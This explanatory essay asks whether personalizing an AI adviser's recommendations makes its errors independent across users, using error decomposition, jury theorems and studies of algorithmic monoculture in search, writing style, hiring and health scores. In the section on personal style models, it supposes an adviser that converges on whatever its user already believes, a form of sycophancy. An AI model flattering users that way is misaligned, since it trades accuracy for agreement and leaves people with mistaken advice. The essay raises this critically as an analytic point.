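# Does personalization make an AI adviser's errors independent across users?

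## What independent errors across users would mean

Millions of people ask AI chatbots for advice on money, health, work and family. A chatbot may personalize, or tailor, its advice based on a user's profile, past conversations, stated goals or feedback on earlier answers. So two people who ask the same model the same question about their savings can get quite different recommendations.

Both recommendations still come from one model, with one body of training data, one prior about users (what the model assumes about a person before it has any information about them) and one value assumption (what it treats as good for the user when it ranks options). Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for reliance by many people or institutions on the same model, or on models with shared components. The worry is that everyone then gets the same things wrong. Whether tailoring remedies this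 depends on whether it makes the model's mistakes independent across users, not just on whether the advice varies.

### Advice, best advice and error

It helps to start with advice that comes as a number, such as the percentage of their savings that people should hold in shares. Write aᵢ for the advice that user i receives and θᵢ for the best advice, meaning the recommendation that would serve user i best by a stated standard. The error is the difference:

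eᵢ = aᵢ − θᵢ

If a saver would do best with 60% in shares and the adviser recommends 45%, the error is −15 percentage points. For advice such as "take the job" or "see a doctor", the error is 1 if the recommendation is wrong and 0 if it is right. This measure is cruder, but the distinctions below still apply.

The words "by a stated standard" matter because philosophers disagree about what is ultimately good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts their theories into hedonist ones (roughly, pleasure and the absence of pain), desire theories (getting what one wants) and objective list theories (certain things are good for people whether or not they want them). The disagreement affects even ordinary advice. If the standard is expected wealth at retirement, perhaps a nervous thirty-year-old should hold 90% in shares; if it also includes the nights she would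 lie awake after a crash, perhaps 50%. Advice to hold 70% would then be 20 points too low by the first standard and 20 points too high by the second.

Jury theorems, which are mathematical results about when many people together decide better than a few, also presuppose that decisions are correct or incorrect by an external standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats this as their central philosophical commitment. Someone who denies that there is any fact about what would serve a user best cannot call an adviser's errors correlated or independent, because on that view there are no errors. The choice of standard can also create or remove a shared error. If a new standard puts everybody's best share 20 points higher, every error drops by 20 points, even though the model's advice is the same.

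### Different advice, same mistake

Output diversity is how much recommendations differ between users, whether or not they are right. It is easy to measure because it doesn't require knowing θᵢ, but people can easily mistake it for independence of errors. Suppose saver A should hold 50% in shares and saver B 80%. The table compares a model that tailors its advice with a model that recommends 65% to everyone.

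| | Saver A | Saver B | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best advice | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Tailored advice | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Error of tailored advice | −10 | −10 | none |
| Uniform advice | 65% | 65% | none |
| Error of uniform advice | +15 | −15 | 30 points |

The tailored recommendations differ by 30 points, as they should, but both are 10 points too low. The uniform advice is the same for both savers, so it is too high for one and too low for the other. A difference between two recommendations is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a difference between their errors. The tailored advice is still better for each saver, by 5 points.

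Two savers are too few to show whether errors are independent, because two unrelated mistakes can both come to −10 by chance. Independence is a property of the process that produces the errors, so establishing it requires data from many users or an argument about that process.

### The arithmetic of a shared error

The simplest description splits each error in two:

eᵢ = c + uᵢ

Here c is the shared error, which is the same for all users of one model, and uᵢ is the user-specific error, which averages to zero over many users. If a model is too cautious about shares with every user, that error is part of c, while a misreading of one saver's remark about an inheritance is part of that saver's uᵢ.

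Suppose that nobody yet knows which model developers will build, so that c is uncertain too, and suppose that the user-specific errors are unrelated to c and to one another. Two users' errors then have only c in common. Their covariance is var(c), and each error has the variance σ² = var(c) + var(u). Dividing the one by the other gives the error correlation:

ρ = var(c) / (var(c) + var(u))

This correlation measures how strongly the adviser's errors for two randomly chosen users move together across the models that developers might have built. It ranges from 0, when the shared error is the same in every model, to 1, when the errors have no user-specific part.

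Now average the errors of n users. The shared part comes through the averaging whole, because every term contains the same c, while the variance of the user-specific part shrinks to var(u)/n. In terms of ρ:

variance of the average error = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With independent errors the variance would be σ²/n, and it would fall towards zero as users joined. With correlated errors it falls only as far as σ²ρ. One can therefore ask how many independent errors would have an average as uncertain as this one. Setting σ² divided by the unknown number equal to the variance above gives the effective number of independent errors:

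effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For a million users and ρ = 0.1, the effective number is about 10. It never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n becomes, and it approaches that limit quickly.

| Error correlation ρ | 10 users | 1,000 users | 1,000,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

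A correlation of ρ = 0.1 between users' errors matters little in a single case but greatly affects the average over many users. Suppose the error in one recommendation has a standard deviation of 20 points. The shared part, c, then has a standard deviation of about 6 points and the user-specific part about 19, so an auditor who reviewed individual files would mostly find user-specific mistakes. Over a million users, the average error would have a standard deviation of 0.02 points if errors were independent, but 6.3 points with ρ = 0.1, almost all of it from c.

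The idea is older than language models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries the information of a smaller number of independent ones, and they called the upper bounds on precision "remarkably low". The same formula now turns up in work on AI systems that vote or forecast together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges, models that decide which of two answers is better. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. (How one would obtain such a figure for advice to users is a question for "How to measure whether errors are shared".)

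Hossain and colleagues warn that the 3.5 does not predict how often the majority is right, and that three or four judges could not replace the ten. Similarly, an effective number of 10 users describes the uncertainty of the average error. It does not mean that only ten people got bad advice, or that the advice was bad.

ρ itself is a ratio, which makes it a poor target. Let a developer add a random number to every recommendation. The variance of u rises, ρ falls, the effective number goes up, and every user can expect worse advice than before, with c exactly where it was. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, decline for this reason to treat a low ρ on its own as evidence of diversity. They credit a change with reducing shared error only if the variance of the shared part falls and the combined answer improves.

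### Independent errors around the wrong average

In the formulas, c is uncertain, but once a particular model is in use, c is a fixed number, say −10, even if nobody knows it. If two users of that model are drawn at random, their errors are −10 + u₁ and −10 + u₂. If u₁ and u₂ are independent, so are the errors, and the correlation between users is zero. Someone who knows the model's average error would still estimate −10 for the second user after learning that the first user's advice was 13 points too low. The advice is still 10 points too low on average, and the average error over a million users will be almost exactly −10.

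The correlation appears when one treats the model as one of many that developers might have built. A regulator who has not yet audited the model might expect its average error to be zero. A first error of −13 is some evidence that the model tends to err low, so with ρ = 0.1, her best linear guess for the next user's error moves from 0 to −1.3. Someone who already knows the model's average error would not revise their guess this way, and both are right about the same users because they start with different information.

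Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, found the same ambiguity in Condorcet's theorem of 1785. The theorem says that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided that each voter is more likely right than wrong and that the votes are independent. Dietrich argues that defenders of the theorem tend to justify the two conditions from different standpoints. They treat judges as competent across cases in general, but as independent given one particular case, with its evidence and circumstances held fixed. A particular case may be misleading, though. If an innocent defendant confesses to protect the real murderer, most judges will convict, even though each decides alone. If the case is allowed to vary, competence becomes plausible again, but the judges' errors rise and fall together. Dietrich concludes that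 the two conditions can't both be justified at once. The same point applies to AI advice, with the model in place of the case.

An AI adviser's errors can be correlated across users even if those users never meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are statistically independent if voters do not influence one another, since common causes also correlate votes. The model that answers two strangers in separate conversations is a common cause of this kind.

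Fortuna and Bertalanič measured both this independence and the shared error, though in their data the shared error belongs to a question instead of a model. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 freely downloadable models to Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate. With the question and the run of the experiment both held fixed, two answers' deviations from the model's average were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032 depending on the model. (Some models got differently worded prompts in different runs, which gave the answers within a run another common cause. With only the question held fixed, the correlation reached 0.65 in one model.) Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Although the answers were nearly independent by the first measure, averaging thirty of them reduced the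 error by a median of only 1.7%. If they had also been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced it by 74 to 79%.

So a study that samples the users of one chatbot and finds their errors uncorrelated has not shown that tailoring removed the shared error. The study must also estimate the average error, which requires θᵢ.

The phrase "the models that developers might have built" is also vague. It could mean the same recipe rerun with a different random seed, or every model that any company might have trained. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that the amount of excess agreement between models depends on the analyst's baseline for independence and on the choice of models and questions. For errors across users, the choice of population determines whether a shared mistake affects ρ or only the mean of c, which the formula for ρ leaves out. If every model in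 the population is 10 points too cautious, perhaps because all of them learned from the same cautious books, then c does not vary and ρ can be zero. The full expected squared error of the average is the variance above plus the square of the mean of c, so a low ρ is good news only if the mean error is also near zero.

### Why the distinction matters

Independent mistakes that are as often too high as too low cancel in the aggregate. A million savers would together hold about the right amount of shares, which matters for markets and pension systems, although a saver whose own advice was 30 points off would still hold the wrong amount. When mistakes vary, people can also detect them without knowing the right answer. If two savers with the same age, income and goals compare notes and find that one was told to hold 40% in shares and the other 70%, at least one recommendation is wrong. If both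 were given the same wrong figure of 40%, they would see no discrepancy and find the agreement reassuring. In *Noise* (excerpted on Maria Shriver's website as *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein compare this to looking at a shooting target from behind, where a viewer can see how widely the shots scatter but not how far they are from the bull's-eye. To detect a shared error, people need something from outside the model, such as later outcomes or an adviser that does not have the same blind spots.

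There are three views of how tailoring affects these errors. The most hopeful is that advice tailored to each person's circumstances goes wrong only where the model gets that person wrong, so the shared error c shrinks towards zero and errors become independent. The opposing view is that tailoring makes a_i and θ_i move together but leaves c in place, because every recommendation still depends on the same prior about users, training data and value assumption. The third view rejects the neat split into c and uᵢ. It holds that tailoring regroups the errors, so that people whom the model treats as the same type, or who hold similar opinions, share errors that differ in direction from everyone else's.

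## The case that tailoring makes mistakes independent

Suppose someone with a loan and $10,000 to spare asks a chatbot whether to repay the loan or invest the money. The right answer depends on the loan's interest rate, whether she has emergency savings and how secure her job is. If she mentions none of this, the model has to answer for a typical borrower. If its assumptions about that borrower are wrong, everyone who asks the same way gets advice biased in the same direction. Once she says the loan costs 19% a year, those assumptions hardly affect the answer.

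The hopeful view generalizes from cases like this. A lot of advice is bad because it ignores the user's circumstances, as a rule of thumb like "hold 60% in shares" does. A model with information about those circumstances relies less on a default shared by all its users, so a fault in the default does less damage. The model can still make mistakes, because one user may have forgotten to mention a second loan, or the model may have misread her repayment fee. But the next user forgets something else, or nothing, and his fees are different. On this view, the errors that remain after tailoring come from details particular to each user, so there is no reason for them to be correlated.

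The case for independence makes two claims. The first is that information about each user displaces the default that users would otherwise share, and the second is that the remaining errors have unrelated causes. Someone could accept the first and still doubt the second. The formal models support the first much better than the second.

### How much users choose to say

Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, built a Bayesian model of people who use an AI for a task they could also do themselves, such as writing a news article. Each person has a taste θ for how the result should turn out, which for a journalist might be her political leaning. Tastes follow a bell curve around the population average, and in the basic version of the model, the AI's prior about users matches that curve exactly.

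The user moves first and decides how much to tell the AI through prompts, corrections and edits. Her effort produces a message s, which equals her taste θ plus some random noise, and more effort means less noise. The AI then combines the message with its prior. Bayes' rule gives the output with the smallest expected squared error, which is a weighted average of the message and the average taste in the prior, μ:

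output = (1 − w)·s + w·μ

w = noise variance / (noise variance + variance of tastes in the prior)

The weight w measures how much the output depends on the default. If a user says nothing, w = 1 and the AI returns μ. If her message were perfectly precise, w would be 0 and the AI would return exactly what she wanted.

Precision costs effort, and perfect precision would cost an infinite amount. If one measures tastes in standard deviations, a user at distance d from the average expects a total loss of

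w(1 − w) + w²d² − (λ/2)·ln w

The first term is the noise from her message that ends up in the output. The second is the pull towards the default, which grows with the square of her distance from the average. The third is the effort of communicating, weighted by λ. She chooses the w that makes the sum smallest, or does the task by hand if that has a smaller fixed loss, Γ. The table shows the formulas' results for λ = 1.

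| User's distance from the average taste | Weight on the default | Average output, as distance from the average taste | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.57 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 2.56 | 0.32 |

People with common tastes accept the default. When explaining takes this much effort, they are everyone within 0.87 standard deviations of the average, or about 61% of users. More unusual people explain what they want, and the further they are from the average, the more they say. The most unusual do without the AI, because explaining what they want would take more effort than doing the job themselves. (With Γ = 1.4, the value in one of the paper's illustrations, this happens only beyond about four standard deviations, which is almost nobody.) People with mildly unusual preferences lose the most, because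 they are far enough from the average to notice the difference but not far enough to bother correcting it.

Castro and colleagues prove that if everyone uses the AI, its outputs vary less than users' tastes, and that the variance of outputs falls as λ, the effort of communicating, rises. At λ = 1, the variance of outputs is a little over half the variance of tastes. Their remedy is to reduce that effort, because the missing variety returns as λ approaches zero. At λ = 0.05, only about 27% of users would accept the default, and those who wrote something would get an output in which the default had a weight of less than 3%. The paper mentions custom instructions and voice input as ways to make communication easier. A chatbot that keeps notes from past conversations presumably lowers λ too, since its users don't have to repeat themselves.

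The paper also considers what happens when the AI is retrained on its users' outputs, round after round. If everyone has to use the AI, the variety of outputs keeps shrinking. If people can also work by hand, the simulations can go in cycles. The most unusual users leave as the AI gets worse for them, their own work adds variety to the next round of training data, and people return once the AI has improved. Easy communication with the AI slows the decline. But in a simplified version with only three possible tastes in the AI's prior, it prevents a collapse only if users keep adjusting how much they tell the AI as it changes.

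If we read θ as the best advice, the gap between output and taste is the error eᵢ. Suppose the best shareholdings average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Without an option to work by hand, a saver who should hold 70% would get 65% on average at λ = 1, and one who should hold 50% would get 55%. Everyone's advice is closer to the middle than it should be, but the errors cancel across the whole population, so the shared error c is zero. Outputs can therefore become much more alike without any shared error, and restoring their variety would not change c. To learn about c from this model, we have to let the default be wrong.

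### When the default is biased

A default can be wrong because the training data lean one way, or because a small group of people rated the answers the model learned from. Castro and colleagues define directional bias as a difference between the average taste in the AI's prior and the true average. They compare it with societal bias, their term for the distance between the average output and the average taste. If we read θ as the best advice, that distance is the size of c, so this part of the paper bears most directly on independence.

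The bias still reaches the output, though users try to offset it. A left-leaning journalist with a right-leaning AI says more about what she wants, or writes the article herself. These efforts make the average output less biased than the default. The bias disappears from the output as either communicating with the AI or doing the task by hand becomes effortless. If both take too much effort for users to attempt, the whole bias passes into the output.

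In between, tailoring removes part of the shared error. If λ = 1, everyone uses the AI, and the default in the savings example is 10 points too low, the formulas imply that the average recommendation is about 3 points too low. This large improvement supports the hopeful view's claim about displacement, but the remaining 3 points are still shared error.

A small bias would also be hard to notice. Users on the favoured side get a better default and have less to explain, users on the other side have more to explain, and the gains and losses almost balance. A developer who tracked only average satisfaction would see almost no change, even though the average output had moved. The paper suggests a second remedy besides easier communication. If everyone uses the AI and communicating takes a lot of effort, users as a whole do better when the AI's prior assumes that they vary more than they really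 do. This prior has a larger variance, so w is smaller and each user's own message counts for more.

This argument works well for taste. Castro and colleagues explicitly assume that the output is functionally correct and that users already know how to do the task, and they leave quality aside. The journalist in their example knows her own politics, so her message is right on average and its only error is noise. A saver who asks how much to hold in shares doesn't know θᵢ, which is why she asks. She can report her age, income and debts, but the model has to turn these into a percentage. If it overestimates the future return on shares, it will recommend too much to her however precisely she describes herself, because the error enters after her message.

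The messages can go wrong together too. If most people understate their spending, then their reports all err in one direction, and more detail of the same kind won't help. In the model, each user's message has its own random noise, so the assumptions already supply the unrelated causes that the hopeful view needs. ("Which shared errors tailoring can remove, and which it leaves" works out when information from users corrects a wrong prior.)

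### Simulated researchers with a personalized AI

A second line of work examines how personalization affects a community searching for good solutions. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 researchers, each making 20 yes-or-no choices about methods, tools and assumptions. The payoff of each choice depends on five of the others, so a change that helps one researcher may hurt a colleague who has made different choices. This is a standard model of search called an NK landscape, where N is the number of choices (20) and K is the number of other choices that affect each one's payoff (5).

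In each round, a researcher either adopts the whole solution of a more successful colleague, flips one of her choices at random, or queries the AI. She keeps the result only if it improves her payoff. The AI can change four of the 20 choices. The uniform version copies those four from a top performer. The personalized version tries all 16 possible settings of the four in combination with the user's other choices and returns the best.

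The paper reports two studies, each with 1,000 simulations per setting. In the "oracle" study, the AI represents a literature assistant, and a query replaces learning from colleagues. In the "quant" study, it represents a data analysis tool, and a query replaces the researcher's own exploration. The paper compares a low query rate of 0.25 with a high one of 0.75. It measures diversity by the Hamming distance, which here is the proportion of choices on which two researchers differ.

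At the low rate in the oracle study, diversity in the community with personalized AI stayed close to that of a community without AI, while it fell faster with the uniform version. The community with personalized AI also found the best solutions at this rate in both studies, although in the quant study it did only slightly better than a mixed community in which half the members had access.

At the high query rate, the personalized community in the oracle study converged on a poor solution, and the mixed community did best. The quant study gave much the same result. The personalized community led at first, but even the community without AI later overtook it. O'Brien and colleagues traced the problem in the quant study to late queries, which improve almost nothing but still use up a turn that a researcher could have spent exploring. In the mixed community, the members without AI keep exploring,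 and the others can copy what they find. But when O'Brien and colleagues raised K to 10, which makes the landscape much more rugged, a higher query rate helped the users of personalized AI.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026), a later paper by three of the same researchers, compares personalization with randomization. The AI influences ten of the 20 choices, and the researchers vary how far these ten form a self-contained problem. The uniform AI copies the ten from the best performer in the community, which reduces diversity by 25% on average. The randomized AI copies them from a random member of the top tenth. The personalized AI finds the one change among the ten that would most help the particular user.

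Personalization improved results across a wide range of problems and kept diversity at or slightly above the level of a community without AI, especially at low rates of use. Randomization still reduced diversity and helped only where the AI's ten choices were largely separate from the rest. Where they were completely separate, randomization slightly beat personalization at every rate of use. In that case, the user's other choices don't affect the AI's part, so there is little context to take into account. The paper also suggests that the personalized AI leads people to the nearest decent solution, where they get stuck. A personalized AI that made two changes did better than one that made a single change.

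Fazelpour and colleagues also tested a version that, like the uniform AI, copies all ten choices from one colleague, but picks the colleague whose choices would work best in the user's situation. It did substantially better than the uniform AI, so fit with the user's circumstances explains much of the advantage. Randomization mostly changed which unsuitable recommendation a person received. These results are a good argument for tailoring recommendations rather than just varying them.

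But the simulations leave out the shared mistakes that worry sceptics. The personalized AI calculates with the true payoffs, so it can't overrate an option for everybody. The 2025 version finds the best setting of the four choices it controls. Fazelpour and colleagues also tried a variant that sometimes suggests a random change instead of the best one, and it performed only slightly worse, but random suggestions are independent across users by construction. A variant in which the AI overrates the same choice for every researcher would test shared error, and it would be easy to add.

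All the researchers also search the same landscape, so the best solution is the same for all of them, whereas θᵢ differs between people who ask for advice. In the 2026 simulations, nearly every community ends up with all its members on one solution, so if that solution falls short of the best, everyone falls short by the same amount. The diversity that personalization preserves is temporary. It reduces the shortfall that members end up sharing, which is valuable, but a shared shortfall is nearly the opposite of independent errors.

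The simulated researchers can also tell at once whether a suggestion improves their payoff, and they reject it if it doesn't. Someone who follows pension advice may wait thirty years to find out. Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge this limit, as well as their assumption that the AI fully knows each user's situation. They warn against reading their results as a naive endorsement of personalization.

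### Personal models that settle on different styles

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) provides perhaps the clearest result in favour of lasting differences. It represents a writer's style as a set of frequencies for features such as words and sentence patterns. Each writer has a preferred style but adapts towards the style of the language model they use. The paper compares three arrangements: one fixed model for everyone, one model that developers keep updating on everyone's text, and personal models that start out identical and then learn partly from their own user.

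Two quantities determine the outcome. Let k be the strength with which authors conform to their model, from 0 to 1. Let g be the degree of personalization, meaning the proportion of each model's new training text that comes from its own user, with the rest from the population. (The paper writes ρ for g, but ρ already stands for error correlation here.) If k is the same for everyone and R is the average preferred style, then under personal models author i ends up with the style

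η·rᵢ + (1 − η)·R, where η = (1 − k)/(1 − gk)

So each author and model settle into their own equilibrium instead of all authors converging on one norm. The distance between any two authors is η times the distance between their preferred styles. With k = 0.8, 20% of that original distance remains without personalization (g = 0), a third at g = 0.5, and all of it at g = 1. In simulations with 100 authors, diversity, measured as the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of authors, rose from about 0.057 at g = 0 to 0.171 at g = 1. This measure is zero when everyone writes alike.

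Such figures reveal little about a shared displacement, as the paper's other two arrangements show. Author i ends up at (1 − k)·rᵢ + k·q with one fixed model of style q, and at (1 − k)·rᵢ + k·R with one model that developers keep updating. In both cases, the distance between any two authors is 1 − k times the original. But the fixed model moves the average author towards q, while the updated model leaves the average (weighted by how much text each author contributes) unchanged. If rᵢ were the best advice for author i, the fixed model would produce a shared error and the updated one would not.

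In the same formulas, the original model's style drops out of the personal equilibria, as someone hoping for independent errors would want. But it also drops out of the updated common model, so the cause is continual training on users' text, and personalization only adds the distance between authors. A chatbot that inserts a user's profile into the prompt of an otherwise fixed model seems closer to the fixed case, where the original style keeps its weight k.

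Thejaswi and colleagues say that their analysis concerns style, not the convergence of content or reasoning. The difference matters most at full personalization (g = 1), where each model ends up writing in its user's preferred style. That is fine for prose, but an adviser that converged on whatever its user already believed would be sycophantic, meaning that it would tend to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Its errors would be only as independent as the users' own errors, and people share many mistaken beliefs about money and health.

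In the paper's model, authors also choose how much to conform. The model implies that if others value distinctiveness, anyone who conforms at all conforms more than is best for the group, because authors ignore how much their own distinctiveness benefits everyone else. Something similar may hold for advice. A user who takes the trouble to describe her situation benefits if her error gets smaller, but not if it becomes less correlated with a stranger's. Even if fuller information did make errors independent, users would have no personal incentive to provide it for that purpose.

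### Evidence from human judgement

*Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to studying errors of judgement than the models of taste, search and style do. The researchers ran experiments in which people worked with an AI, then used the data to simulate the "wisdom of crowds", where many people's combined answers beat most individual ones. In these simulations, groups with AI assistance were far less effective than groups without it. The researchers propose personalized AI advice as one remedy, and they report that such interventions perform well for both individuals and crowds.

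A defender of tailoring should rely on this result most, since it concerns whether people together get the answer right. But it doesn't show which part of the error tailoring changed. A crowd's answer can improve because the AI misleads everyone less, in which case c has shrunk. It can also improve because people rely on the AI in different ways and keep more of their own knowledge, so more of their errors cancel. In the second case, an AI with the same faulty assumptions about its users would still give advice with the same bias, and people who followed it without a crowd to correct them would be no better off.

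## The case that a shared model keeps mistakes systematic

Two people who fill in the same tax form enter different figures and get different bills. If the form tells everyone to deduct an allowance that no longer exists, both bills are too low, and more careful answers won't help. People who expect a shared model's mistakes to stay systematic think of personalized advice in this way. A user's details are inputs to a function, and the function is the same for everyone:

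aᵢ = f(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is all the information that the model has about user i, including her question. Tailoring gives the model a richer xᵢ but leaves f as it was. If f contains a fault, it reaches everyone whose details pass through the faulty part, however varied the recommendations look. (A developer who retrained a separate copy of the model for each user would change f as well, though all the copies would start from the same original.)

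### Three sources of shared error

The fault can lie in the prior about users, the training data or the value assumption. Some of these faults are much easier than others to detect from facts about the user.

Suppose a model assumes that people who ask for a running plan already exercise twice a week. Beginners who give no details get a plan that is too hard for them. Because the mistake is about the user, facts about the user can expose it, and someone who writes that she hasn't run for ten years gets an easier plan. But she has to realize that this is worth mentioning, and the model's assumption also affects how it interprets what she says. If she calls herself "fairly active", the model has to turn that into hours per week, and the assumption will lead it to pick a higher number. Castro and colleagues' directional-bias result also applies here, since part of a biased default survives when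 correcting it takes effort.

A model's false belief about the world is harder for users to correct. Suppose a visa took three months when the developer collected the training data and now takes six. A nurse, a student and a retired couple ask when they should apply. The model works around the nurse's contract, the student's term dates and the couple's house sale, so it gives three different dates. Each date is three months too late, and details about the users' jobs, savings and families can't correct the error because they contain no information about visa processing times.

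A user could expose this fault by reporting, for example, that she applied to the office in January and had heard nothing by May. Her report might improve the advice she gets, but it would help other users only if the developer used it to update the model. Having the model look up the current waiting time would avoid the mistake for everyone, but that isn't personalization, because every user needs the same correction.

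Suppose a model ranks careers by expected income, and a teacher asks whether she should change jobs. Her degree, home town and work history help the model estimate her pay in each career more accurately, and it recommends the best-paid job she could realistically get. But if she cares more about long holidays with her children than about pay, the model is still ranking careers by the wrong criterion. Feedback may not reveal the mistake either, because a developer who checks whether users earn more after following the advice may well find that they do.

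Facts about the teacher's circumstances don't expose this fault, but a statement of what she wants can. She might write that she would give up some pay for free summers. But unless she says how much, the model falls back on a default about what a summer is worth. It is also less clear what would show that the model was wrong. The visa office eventually shows that the waiting time was wrong, but someone who thinks income is the right measure of a career would deny that the model made a mistake, and further facts about the teacher wouldn't refute him.

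### From shared hiring algorithms to shared advice

The argument comes from work on hiring and lending. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) begins with a comparison to farming, where one pathogen can destroy a whole region's identical crops. A shared algorithm might likewise work well until conditions change and then fail everywhere at once. The paper shows that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without such a change.

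In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest candidate still available on its ranking. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking. The firms' own rankings are independent of each other, while the algorithm's ranking is more accurate but identical for both.

The theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who comes first, the top candidate on either ranking must be better on average than the second candidate on that ranking. Second, a firm that chooses second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would rather use whatever the other does. Yet when both firms use it, they do worse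 in total than if both had ranked the candidates themselves.

An invented example shows how this can happen. One of three candidates is good, and the other two are worthless to both firms.

| | Firm's own ranking | Algorithm's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidate comes first | 60% | 65% |
| Good candidate comes second | 25% | 22% |
| Good candidate comes third | 15% | 13% |
| One of the firms hires the good candidate, if both use this method | 89% | 87% |

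If both firms use the algorithm and it ranks the good candidate last, neither firm hires her. If they rank candidates separately, the second firm may spot the good candidate the first one missed. Yet neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm, because using it raises a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate whatever its competitor does. The chance rises from 42.7% to 43.5% if the competitor also uses the algorithm, and from 44.5% to 47.7% if the competitor does its own ranking.

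The algorithm in this model needn't be biased. Its ranking is one random draw that both firms use, much as the shared error c is one draw that affects every user of a chatbot. But the welfare loss depends on the firms competing for the same candidates. Two people who ask for running plans don't compete, so the theorem doesn't show that sharing an adviser makes them worse off. It is more relevant to people who ask the same chatbot which flat to bid for. The model also assumes that each candidate is worth the same to both firms, so there is no reason to tailor the ranking to each firm.

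Even in hiring, the loss of welfare may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on that loss in a hiring market with advice. It concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets that fit its model, but leaves the question open for some other models.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) looked at the applicants instead of the firms. They extended the idea of monoculture to systems that are similar, but not identical, because they are built from the same parts. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that if systems share components such as training data or an underlying model, more people will get a bad outcome from every system they deal with. They call this a systemic failure, as when every employer rejects the same applicant.

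One measure of the overlap is the observed rate of systemic failure divided by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. Suppose two systems each misjudge two of the same four people. If they misjudge the same two, both systems fail for 50% of the people. The expected rate is 25%, so the ratio is 2.

The researchers tested the effect of sharing data among models by having them predict different facts about the same people. The three datasets covered 1,000 German credit contracts, 3.6 million people in a US census survey and 21,790 American law students. The census models, for instance, predicted whether people had a job, how their income compared with the poverty threshold and whether they had health insurance. The researchers compared models all trained on the same sample of people with models each trained on its own sample of the same population.

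Models that shared a sample generally failed the same people more often than models with separate samples did, even though the two groups had almost identical error rates. But in some cases, the failures of the models with separate samples overlapped as much or more.

The results were more mixed for foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In one experiment, the researchers adapted the image model CLIP to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Models they trained from scratch failed together the most, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The researchers conjecture that CLIP's much larger training set kept the adapted models from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

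The amount of overlap also depended on how the foundation model was adapted. Probing, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a simple classifier on top, produced more overlap than finetuning, which adjusts all the model's parameters. This held for both CLIP and the language model RoBERTa, which the researchers adapted to four text classification tasks. But a third method, BitFit, changed less than 0.1% of RoBERTa's parameters and produced about as little overlap as finetuning. The proportion of a model that stays the same is therefore a poor guide to how far its mistakes will be shared. This limits what we can infer from the probing result about a chatbot that receives a user's profile in its prompt, which also keeps its parameters unchanged.

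*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites this work as support for the component-sharing hypothesis for both shared data and shared foundation models. The experiments support the hypothesis much better for shared data than for shared foundation models. They also measure how often several systems fail one person, so they are only indirect evidence of how often one AI adviser fails several people for the same reason.

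Bommasani and colleagues don't propose personalization as a remedy. They mention that a vendor could customize its hiring algorithm for each client, but only as one way real hiring may be more complicated than their example. To reduce the overlap, they discuss regulation and other compliance mechanisms, because no single organization is responsible for it and one acting alone can't always fix it.

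### Individual health scores with the wrong target

A case from American health care shows more directly how individual outputs can share a fault. Health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined a widely used one, typical of an approach that affected millions of patients. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score.

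The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score had measured need equally well in both groups, these patients should have been about equally ill, but the Black patients were considerably sicker, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

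The algorithm predicted health care costs and treated them as a measure of need. But as Obermeyer and colleagues explain, the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same level of need. The algorithm therefore rated Black patients as healthier than they were.

Suppose two patients are equally ill, but care for one costs $10,000 a year and care for the other costs $7,000 because she has trouble getting to see a doctor. A perfect prediction of cost would still rank the second patient well below the first. More detailed records would improve the prediction of cost but wouldn't close the gap, because cost is the wrong target.

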